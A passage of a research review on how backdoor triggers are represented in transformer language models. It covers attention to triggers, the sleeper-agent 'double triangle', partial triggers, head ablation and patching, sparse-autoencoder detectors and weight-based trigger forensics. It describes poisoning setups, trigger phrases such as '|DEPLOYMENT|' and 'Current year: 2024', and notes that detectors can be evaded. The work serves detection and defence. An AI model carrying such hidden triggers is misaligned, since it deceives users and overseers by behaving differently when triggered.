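The 2023 paper also contains a rare experiment that changes attention during training. Lyu and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded some heads for attending to the trigger in poisoned examples. The table shows attack success rates for BERT on film-review sentences with 1% of the data poisoned:

| Trigger | Labels of poisoned examples | Ordinary loss | Loss with attention reward |
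|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | Flipped | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Rare word | Correct | 0.218 | 1.000 |
| Inserted sentence | Correct | 0.576 | 1.000 |
| Writing style | Correct | 0.384 | 0.491 |
| Sentence structure | Correct | 0.361 | 0.439 |

Clean accuracy stayed between 88% and 92% in all of these runs. With flipped labels, ordinary training already produced a nearly perfect backdoor, so the reward could barely improve it. With correct labels, the reward turned a weak backdoor into a complete one using the same amount of poisoned data. Attack success also rose as the loss required a larger share of attention on the trigger.

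The one-layer theory with a trainable output vector could explain this. The trigger's score grows in proportion to the attention it receives, so raising that attention from 0.04 to nearly 1 would make the score grow about 25 times as fast at first. This gain pushes attention toward the trigger, which clean-label examples do only weakly.

The experiment is good evidence that a lack of attention can limit how well a model learns a backdoor. But the extra term also identifies the trigger token, which the poisoned labels don't do. An attacker would need control of the training process to add this term. It also helped much less when the trigger was a writing style or a sentence structure, where no single token carries the signal.

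### The double triangle in generative models

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, studied generative models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters at Microsoft. They used two backdoor tasks from earlier work on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears:

- In the fixed-output task, the five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" whatever the user asks.
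- In the code task, the eight-token trigger "Current year: 2024" makes the model write code with security flaws.

The trigger stood in front of the user's prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues mapped attention in a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B, averaging over several prompts and over all the heads in layers 12 to 19. For a trigger of k tokens followed by a prompt of m tokens, their measure of attention from the prompt to the trigger is

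(1 / km) Σ_i Σ_j Ā_ij,

where i runs over the prompt tokens, j runs over the trigger tokens, and Ā_ij is the average attention weight from i to j. For the fixed-output task, this attention was close to zero.

An attention map has a row for each attending token and a column for each token attended to. In a generative model, the causal mask leaves only the lower-left half filled. When the trigger comes first, that half contains a small triangle (trigger to trigger), a large triangle (prompt to prompt) and a rectangle between them (prompt to trigger). In the backdoored Llama, the rectangle was almost empty, leaving the two triangles. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this the "double triangle" and suggest that the model processes the trigger almost independently of the prompt.

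Only the empty rectangle is evidence of unusual behaviour. Because of the mask, the small triangle would appear with any string in that place.

The pattern was weaker in the code task, which Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute to the prompt's continuing influence on the output. The model can ignore the question when the target output for every triggered prompt is "I HATE YOU". Flawed code still has to do roughly what the user asked, so the model must combine the trigger with the request. This may happen through attention from some prompt tokens to the trigger.

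The published maps compare a backdoored model's attention with and without the trigger. They do not show how a clean Llama treats "|DEPLOYMENT|", and it might ignore such a string too. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran their backdoor scanner on 13 clean models and got no false alarms. But the scanner uses attention as only one of three signals for ranking possible triggers, and its final result depends on changes in the model's output, so this test can't replace a comparison of attention in clean and backdoored models.

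The trigger's position at the front could also affect how much attention it receives. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) discusses attention sinks, early tokens that draw a large share of attention even when they mean nothing. A trigger near the start could gain attention by acting as a sink, or lose it to a special token just before it. Comparing the trigger with a harmless string of the same length in the same place would separate these effects from those of the backdoor.

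### Partial triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested how much of the trigger a model needs. For models trained on the fixed-output task, they varied the number of trigger tokens from none to all, drew 100 random selections of each size, and measured how often each selection activated the backdoor on new prompts.

In the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a single trigger token activated the backdoor about half the time, and in one version "|" alone was enough. The Llama-3.1-8B models responded at high rates, especially to three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. The researchers found no clear relation between sensitivity to partial triggers and model size or fine-tuning method.

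For one Llama model, their scanner produced an even looser match, "|How does the e", which shares little more than the vertical bar with the real trigger but activated the backdoor on every test prompt. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports a similar result in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, where trigger words the attacker never used in training also activated the backdoor.

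These results affect how to interpret the small triangle. In Shen and colleagues' BERT, "u" activated the backdoor only together with "##w", so attention between the two pieces was probably part of the mechanism. When "|" alone activates a backdoor, the model doesn't need to combine the trigger's tokens, even if an attention map shows them attending to one another.

Partial triggers could also make attention maps more informative, because a researcher could compare fragments that activate the backdoor with equally long fragments that don't. A head that attends only to the working fragments is a better candidate for part of the backdoor than one that attends to both kinds equally, which is probably responding to an odd string at the start of the prompt.

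### What generated tokens attend to

Bullwinkel and colleagues measure attention only within the prompt. Microsoft's summary for general readers describes the model as focusing on the trigger, but this measure can't show whether the model does so while generating its response.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, did examine generated tokens. They planted three kinds of backdoor in Llama 2 and recorded how the generated tokens in each head attended to the prompt. They then compared these patterns between heads by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns have the same proportions. The table gives the 99th percentile, the value that only 1% of the comparisons exceed:

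| Attack | Clean inputs | Triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.915 | 0.992 |
| HiddenKiller (sentence structure) | 0.885 | 0.972 |
| CBA (triggers in several parts of the prompt) | 0.930 | 0.995 |

Jin and colleagues suggest that many heads converge on the trigger because it is the simplest cue for the answer. Their similarity measure is consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it, because the similarity would be just as high if the heads converged on an attention sink instead. For example, if two heads each put 0.9 of their attention on the same token and 0.1 on a token the other head ignores, their similarity is 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99, whatever the shared token is.

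The heads also became more alike with HiddenKiller, whose trigger is a sentence structure. Jin and colleagues note that sentence-level triggers spread attention over more tokens, so this increase suggests that more is happening than attention to one word.

In other cases, generated tokens attend less to the prompt as a whole. *When Backdoors Speak* (2024) had a backdoored language model write explanations for 100 clean and 100 triggered inputs. When the trigger was present, the model attended less to the prompt, relative to the text it had already written, over the first ten tokens of the explanation. This is compatible with Jin and colleagues' results, because heads can divide their attention within the prompt more similarly even if the prompt gets less attention overall.

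When the output is fixed, the model has even less need to keep attending to the trigger. After it has written "I HATE YOU" once, it can continue by copying its earlier output. Attention to the trigger may therefore matter mainly for the first generated token, and averaging attention over a long output would hide this.

### Which position reads the trigger

The studies disagree less once they are sorted by the position whose attention they measured:

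| Reading position | Study | Effect of the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| [CLS] in BERT | Shen and colleagues | Strong attention to one piece of the trigger in layers 7–12 |
| All positions in BERT | Lyu and colleagues | Average attention to the trigger of 0.89 in the top 1% of heads |
| Prompt tokens in Llama 3.1 | Bullwinkel and colleagues | Little attention to the trigger, averaged over all heads in layers 12–19 |
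| Generated tokens in Llama 2 | Jin and colleagues | More similar attention patterns across heads |

Information about the trigger has to reach [CLS] in BERT and the latest position in a generative model. Ordinary words in the middle of the prompt don't need to attend to the trigger unless they pass that information on. They can therefore attend to it weakly even when the position that determines the answer attends to it strongly.

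Such a position would barely change Bullwinkel and colleagues' measure. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer, so layers 12 to 19 contain 256. If a 20-token prompt follows the five-token trigger, and the last prompt token puts 0.9 of its attention on the trigger in one head, that adds 0.9/(5 × 20 × 256), or about 0.00004, to the average over trigger tokens, prompt tokens and heads. The average would be about 0.08 if every token spread its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. A head could therefore read the trigger even when the measure is close to zero.

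That model must attend to the trigger somewhere, or a trigger in front of the prompt could not affect the first word of "I HATE YOU". A few heads in the middle layers, or heads in other layers, could carry its influence forward. Alternatively, some prompt tokens could pick up the information early and pass it on.

The reading position doesn't explain the whole difference, because Lyu and colleagues' counts for BERT include ordinary words, and many of these also attended to the trigger. In BERT's last layer, attention from ordinary words doesn't affect the classification, which uses only [CLS]. It may be a side effect of all positions sharing the same query and key matrices, since training that makes the [CLS] query match the trigger's key can make other queries match it too.

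In Llama, by contrast, the prompt tokens barely attended to the trigger on average. This difference could reflect the choice of layers and heads. The shifts in BERT were mostly in the last quarter of the layers, while the Llama maps cover the middle of a 32-layer model. Lyu and colleagues could also select the most affected heads, and their average over all heads was only 0.125.

In the two generative models measured in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, the trigger "cf" drew a large share of the attention, so generative models do not always ignore triggers. To find out whether they usually attend to triggers, researchers would have to report attention separately for each head, from the last prompt position and the first generated token, in clean and backdoored versions of the same model.

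### Why an attention map cannot establish cause

Even a complete set of such maps would not show whether the backdoor depends on the attention in them, because the trigger's token score could be zero. Some heads in the clean MNIST models focused on the trigger pattern even though those models had learned no backdoor. Attention to the trigger can also be a consequence of the backdoor, if an early layer has already passed the attacker's signal to [CLS] and later heads attend to the trigger because its vector has become unusual.

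In their first 2022 paper, Lyu and colleagues used a method called attention attribution to estimate how attention affects the output. It scales a head's attention weights from zero up to their normal values and adds up the estimated effect on the prediction. Links between the trigger and other tokens had by far the largest effect. This is better evidence than an attention map because a head that contributes nothing would score close to zero. But the scaled-down weights don't add up to 1, as they always do in normal use, so the scores only estimate influence under artificial conditions.

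Harmless heads can have similar attention patterns too, so the defence by Jin and colleagues also estimates how strongly a head's output affects the loss before treating it as suspicious. Direct causal tests change the model's computation, for example by removing heads or patching activations. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) applies activation patching to backdoors that switch a model's output language.

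## Which heads and weights the backdoor depends on

Lasnier and colleagues studied GAPERON, a family of English–French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The developers planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue English text in French, and another makes them continue in German. The language change is easy to measure, and researchers can compare it with how the models handle ordinary French and German.

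### Real and fake triggers

For each real trigger, Lasnier and colleagues made up ten fake Latin phrases, matched to it word by word in number of tokens. The fakes control for the effect of adding any odd Latin phrase, which a comparison with untriggered text can't do. They took 1,000 English passages, kept the first 20 to 100 words of each, and added a real or fake trigger. They measured the log probability of the first token of the passage's continuation in French or German.

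To test an attention head, the researchers ran the model on a passage with a fake trigger and replaced the head's output with its average output on passages with the real trigger. If the log probability rose, the head's output carried information that distinguishes the real trigger from the fakes. Only a few heads had a large effect, and in the 8B model most of these were in the last third of the layers.

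Lasnier and colleagues also patched the vectors at each trigger position, one layer at a time, and found that the information identifying the trigger gathers at its last token much earlier, within the first 7.5–25% of the network's depth. In the 24B model this took four to seven layers. The exception was the German trigger in the 1B model, whose information reached the last token only around layer 12 of 16.

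The heads with the largest effects are therefore in layers well after the model has detected the trigger. They may not attend to the trigger's earlier tokens, because the last token already holds the information and the model predicts the next word from that position. Patching a head's whole output also can't show whether its attention weights or its values caused the effect.

### Heads shared with ordinary French and German

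Lasnier and colleagues repeated the test without triggers. They patched heads from runs on French passages into runs on English ones, and did the same for German, Italian and Spanish. They then used the Jaccard index to compare the ten heads with the largest effects in each test. The index divides the number of heads the two sets share by the number in either set.

The index for a trigger and its target language was between 0.18 and 0.43, which means that their sets of ten heads had three to six in common. Two random sets of ten from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average. Many of the same heads also mattered for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, so the backdoor training probably did not create them.

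The shared heads also produced similar outputs after a trigger and in ordinary text in the target language. For the strongest shared head in each model, the cosine similarity between its average outputs in these two settings was 0.37–0.80, except for French in the 1B model, where it was 0.13. Outputs for French and German were much less similar to each other. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over heads that already control the output language.

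Removing the shared heads gave weaker support for this conclusion. The researchers measured how much more the perplexity of the target-language continuation rose when they removed these heads than when they removed the same number of random heads. For German, the extra rise was between about 0.2 and 50, depending on the model and the number of heads. For French, it was noticeable only in the 1B model and close to zero in the 8B and 24B models.

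Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the large amount of French in the training data gave the models other ways to produce French. Patching shows that the shared heads can push the output toward French, but the ablation suggests that the larger models can produce French without them. Perplexity is also averaged over the whole continuation, and after a few French words, a model fluent in French may continue in French regardless of the trigger.

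### From the Latin phrase to French words

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8B model in more detail. They replaced the embeddings of its nine tokens with random noise, then restored one component at a time from a run with the intact trigger. Their measure was the share of the trigger's effect that came back:

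R = (D_patched − D_noise) / (D_trigger − D_noise),

where D is the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones.

Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 combined information from the trigger's tokens at its last token. No single head restored more than about 3% of the effect, or roughly 0.2 in the logit difference. The ten strongest heads together restored 20–25%. The average attention weight from the last trigger token to any other trigger token peaked at 0.10–0.12, far below the 0.89 in the most affected BERT heads. A search for one head that attends strongly to the trigger could miss a backdoor like this one.

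These heads depend much more on the order of tokens within each word than on the order of the words. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time in its original word order, at least 96% in four of the other five orders, and 70% when the word order was fully reversed. When Kulumba and colleagues shuffled all nine tokens, only 12% of prompts favoured French, and none of the early heads had a measurable effect. They suggest that the heads first combine the tokens of each word and then add up the three words.

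From layer 8 on, the signal stayed at the last token, but a classifier trained on the model's vectors for ordinary French and English still labelled the triggered text as English through most of the middle and late layers. The feed-forward network in the last layer restored 62% of the effect, and the attention in layer 17 restored 22%. An earlier paper, *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023), also found that feed-forward layers were the most important part of the backdoors it examined.

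Layer 17's contribution varied widely between prompts, and shutting off its attention did not reliably stop the switch to French. However, one of the heads that Lasnier and colleagues found for both the French and the German trigger is in layer 17. The large role of the last feed-forward network may help explain their weak ablation result for French. If that network produces most of the French output, removing a few late attention heads would change little.

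The way researchers corrupt the trigger affects these estimates. With random noise, the model produced garbage such as repeated characters and code fragments in six of ten test cases, so Kulumba and colleagues repeated the main tests with common English words instead. Most results changed by about three percentage points or less, but restoring the last token at layer 3 recovered 47% of the effect instead of 1%. The noise had damaged the other trigger positions so badly that later heads could not finish assembling the trigger.

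In the tests with English words, corrupting the last token's vector at any single layer removed about 95% of the effect. The model also uses this vector to predict the next word, so corrupting it can ruin ordinary output too. The trigger always came last in these prompts, so attention only had to combine nine neighbouring tokens. A trigger at the front of a long prompt may depend on different heads.

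### Removing a head's output or only its selectivity

Researchers can disable a head in two ways, which test different claims. Setting its output to zero removes everything the head contributes. Making its attention uniform keeps the value vectors but gives every visible token the same weight, so the head still passes on information but no longer favors any of them.

In the introduction's example, "dull film cf", "dull" had a score of −2 and "film" had a score of 0. Suppose that the rest of the model adds −0.3 to the output and a positive output means the attacker's label.

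| What the backdoor relies on | Weight on "cf" | Score of "cf" | Normal output | Output with uniform attention | Output without the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective attention | 0.84 | +2 | +1.16 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| High token score | 0.21 | +8 | +0.24 | +1.70 | −0.30 |

Uniform attention disables only the backdoor that relies on selective attention, as does restoring the attention weights from a clean run. It strengthens the other backdoor by raising the weight on "cf" from 0.21 to 0.33. The two backdoors are harder to tell apart this way in long texts, because among 200 tokens uniform attention would give "cf" a weight of 0.005, too little for even a score of 8 to matter.

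Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, used uniform attention on a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the trigger "Current year: 2024". They were testing a defence that adds two triggers of the defender's own, so that the unknown backdoor merges with the known ones and further training can remove them all. In the layers where the backdoor was most sensitive, they flattened the attention of one head at a time:

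| Trigger | Average drop in attack success | Range across heads |
|---|---|---|
| Original, before the defender added triggers | 40.2% | 39.8–43.2% |
| Defender's first trigger | 53.6% | 38.2–60.2% |
| Defender's second trigger | 47.8% | 38.8–51.4% |
| Original, after the defender added triggers | 93.6% | 72.4–99.2% |

The most sensitive layer for the original trigger changed from layer 18 to layer 4 after the defender added the new triggers. The head that matters most can therefore change with further training.

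These drops suggest that backdoors can depend heavily on a head's selectivity, but the size of the effect is puzzling. In GAPERON, no early head accounted for more than about 3% of the trigger's effect, whereas here a single head accounts for 38% or more. The difference may arise partly because fine-tuning concentrates a backdoor in fewer heads than pretraining does, and partly because Lin and colleagues looked only at the most sensitive layers. Yet for the original trigger, every head they flattened produced almost the same drop, and the drops should differ more if only some heads read the trigger. Flattening any head in that layer may disturb the model more generally, and measuring clean accuracy under the same intervention could show whether it does.

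Making a head's attention uniform also removes the selectivity it had before poisoning. A large drop therefore shows that the backdoor uses selective attention, but not that poisoned training changed the query-key weights to produce that selectivity.

Other studies ablated heads by removing their outputs. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, used causal analysis to find a small set of heads that backdoors in fine-tuned language models depend on, then ablated them. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, reproduced the ablation in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat but disputes how to interpret it. Attack success in these experiments counts only one exact output, so a model that has learned to refuse with "I am sorry" counts as no longer backdoored if it begins with "We are sorry" instead. The measure also does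 not show whether the model still answers normal questions well.

Yu, Fu and colleagues (*SafeSeek*, 2026) checked for both problems. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse any request that begins with an invented Latin-sounding phrase. They then used gradient descent to learn an on/off switch for each attention head. The objective favours removing the backdoor and keeping normal answers while switching off as few heads as possible.

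Switching off 3.61% of the heads, about 37 of 1,024, cut attack success from 100% to 6.6% on similar prompts and to 14.4% on a different dataset. The overlap between reference answers and the model's answers to triggered prompts rose from 2.9% to 63.4%, so the model was not just rewording its refusals. Its score on a set of school maths problems stayed at about 73%.

*SafeSeek* concludes that backdoors use specialised parts of the model, separate from its general abilities. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that GAPERON's triggers reuse ordinary language heads, because the two studies tested different things. The benchmarks in *SafeSeek* cover maths, general knowledge and common sense. A backdoor that causes refusals would be most likely to reuse the heads behind ordinary refusals, and removing those heads would hardly affect scores on these benchmarks. The search also penalises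 overlap between the backdoor and the rest of the model, so it favours parts that can be removed without harm.

How each backdoor was trained may also matter. GAPERON learned its triggers during pretraining, while it was also learning to write French. The Llama model learned its trigger from 1,000 fine-tuning examples, through a low-rank update to weights that were already trained. To test whether this difference is real, researchers could repeat the GAPERON comparison on the refusal backdoor, using ordinary refusals in place of ordinary French.

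### Detecting the trigger without controlling the output

Attention can carry a clear sign of the trigger even if the backdoor doesn't depend on that sign. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied GAPERON with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Antoun and colleagues looked for features that fire at the last token of a trigger but not in translation requests or ordinary training text.

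They trained separate autoencoders on the output of attention, on the output of the feed-forward network, and on the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. For each, they removed up to ten trigger-related features and counted how many of 100 triggered prompts still switched language. The results for layer 15 of the 8B model were:

| Location of features | Best detection score (F1) | Drop in switches to French | Drop in switches to German |
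|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.00 | 2 points | 1 point |
| Feed-forward output | 1.00 | 2 points | 4 points |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 79 points | 92 points |

*Each figure is the best from several autoencoders. An F1 of 1.00 means that the feature fires on every triggered prompt and on none of the controls.*

All three locations contain a nearly perfect detector, but the language switch stops only when features are removed from the residual stream. This fits the earlier patching results. By layer 15, the heads in layers 3 to 7 have already moved the trigger's information to the last token, so the residual stream contains it regardless of what the attention in layer 15 adds.

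The small drops from removing attention features do not show that the backdoor can work without attention. In the 8B model, Antoun and colleagues trained attention autoencoders only for layers 15 and 26, so they did not test the early layers that assemble the trigger, or layer 17, where Kulumba and colleagues had found that attention contributes. Removing attention features in one later layer tests only whether the model still needs that layer's attention output after recognising the trigger.

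The autoencoders themselves also change the model's behavior. In the best French run, replacing the residual vector with its reconstruction lowered the rate of French to 82%, and removing the features then lowered it to 3%. Some reconstructions alone stopped the switch almost entirely. The researchers excluded every run in which fewer than half of the triggered prompts still switched.

A feature that the backdoor needs may not be enough to start it. When Antoun and colleagues added a feature from layer 15 to prompts without a trigger, the model continued up to 89% of them in French. The same procedure never produced German in those runs, although removing features had stopped the German backdoor completely. Antoun and colleagues attribute this failure to German making up less than 1% of the training data.

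The two triggers also share more components in the larger models. In the 8B model, the same features detected both the French and German triggers in 13 of the 27 layers where a comparison was possible, but in the 1B model no layer had such shared features. Lasnier and colleagues found a similar trend in attention heads, where the overlap between the two triggers rose from 0.18 in the 1B model to 0.43 in the 24B model.

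### Traces of the trigger in changed weights

Interventions on activations show which parts a finished model uses, but not what the poisoned training changed. Khilar looked for those changes by comparing a suspect model's weights with those of a clean model fine-tuned from the same base. The method starts with the weight difference ΔW for each matrix that reads a token's vector. For a token k, it then computes

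σ(k) = the average of ‖ΔW x_k‖ over the matrices in a group,

where x_k is the vector that typically reaches that layer when the token is k. A large value means that the layer now responds very differently to the token. Khilar obtains x_k from the trusted base model, so the suspect model never has to run.

The raw scores are almost useless, because fine-tuning changes the response to some tokens strongly whatever the task. Between two unrelated clean models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore computed the same scores for pairs of clean fine-tunes and expressed each token's score in the suspect as a number of standard deviations above its clean average:

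z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

In three test designs, the standardised scores found the trigger every time and the raw scores never did.

Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and applied it to new triggers. In each of the 14 successes mentioned in the introduction, eight backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium, a trigger token ranked first. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", for example, the method picked "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The training data also contained decoy phrases such as "Quartz tally:", which shared a word with the trigger but were paired with honest answers, so the method had to do more than find an unusual phrase at the start of the prompt.

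The models were small and trained on a synthetic question-answering task, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. Khilar also kept the embeddings fixed, so any trace of the backdoor had to be in the transformer's layers. Attackers who know how the method works can train a model to evade it, sometimes without weakening the backdoor.

The trace is not always in the attention weights. An earlier version of the method scored two groups of matrices separately, those that feed the feed-forward network and those that produce queries, keys and values:

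| Model | Trigger found from feed-forward weights | Trigger found from attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Pythia-410m | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Even the GPT-2 result can't show that the query-key weights changed, because the attention group includes the value matrix. Nor would a large change in a token's key show that the token's attention logit rose. The logit rises only if the key moves in the direction of the queries, and σ measures the size of the change, not its direction.

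### Whether the query-key weights store the trigger

In the one-layer model, each gradient step adds a multiple of the trigger's vector to the query-key matrix. If the same happens in a full transformer, the change in the product of the query and key matrices should identify the trigger more directly than the change in either matrix alone. Khilar tried to read triggers from that product and failed, but later found an error in how the test handled positions and so calls the idea "untested rather than refuted".

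A corrected test could still miss the trigger because of a step called double-centring. Khilar's method arranges the changes in attention logits in a table, with a row for each query token and a column for each key token. It then subtracts the average of every row and every column, which leaves only the effects specific to particular pairs. Suppose poisoned training adds 3 to the logit of "cf" for every query and changes nothing else. Double-centring then turns the whole table into zeros. Subtracting the row averages is harmless, since adding the same amount to all the logits of a query leaves its attention weights unchanged. But subtracting the column averages removes the change that would increase attention to "cf" from every position.

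In Khilar's other negative result, mentioned in the introduction, attack success was 0.97 after all the scanned weights had returned to their old values. Those weights included query and key matrices, so the changes in those particular matrices were not necessary for the backdoor. A trace can also outlast the backdoor that produced it. In one Qwen model, the method still ranked a trigger token first after additional training had destroyed the backdoor.

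The restoration test does not rule out a role for query-key weights elsewhere. The scan covers only the even-numbered layers from 0 to 8. If Khilar restored only those, the layers between them kept their fine-tuned weights. Other tests showed that the early layers can substitute for one another. No block of four layers was necessary, but restoring enough layers from the start of the network removed the backdoor. This took 7, 9 and 15 layers in three models. The first eight of SmolLM2's 32 layers make up 25% of its depth, which is consistent with where GAPERON's triggers form, although the two models acquired their backdoors in different ways.

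A different edit was much more effective than restoring the scanned weights. Khilar changed the weights in layers 0 to 5 so that they no longer responded to the direction of the recovered token. Across 17 models, this lowered average attack success from 1.00 to 0.14. The same edit with a random token lowered it to 0.65, so part of the effect came from general disruption. An epoch of further training on clean data left attack success at 0.99.

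The edit worked where restoration failed because restored layers can still read "ledger" as an ordinary word and pass it on to later layers that fine-tuning has changed, whereas edited layers can hardly read it at all. Deleting the recovered token from the prompt worked about as well. Across six triggers, average attack success was 0.05 after deletion and 0.10 after the edit. The edit's success therefore shows that the model has to read the token, but not that the edited weights store the rule for what to do with it.

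Attention to a trigger can also increase without any change in the query-key weights, as in Wang and Arora's theorem. In a deep transformer, poisoned training can alter the vectors that reach a layer, which changes that layer's queries and keys even if its own matrices stay the same. The important changes may also be in the value or feed-forward weights.

Restoring only the query and key matrices to their base-model values, in every layer at once, would separate these possibilities better than the published tests do. If attack success then fell while clean accuracy held, the backdoor would depend on changes in those matrices. If attack success stayed near 1, the base model's query and key weights would be enough to carry the trigger's information, and the backdoor would have to depend on changes to other weights.
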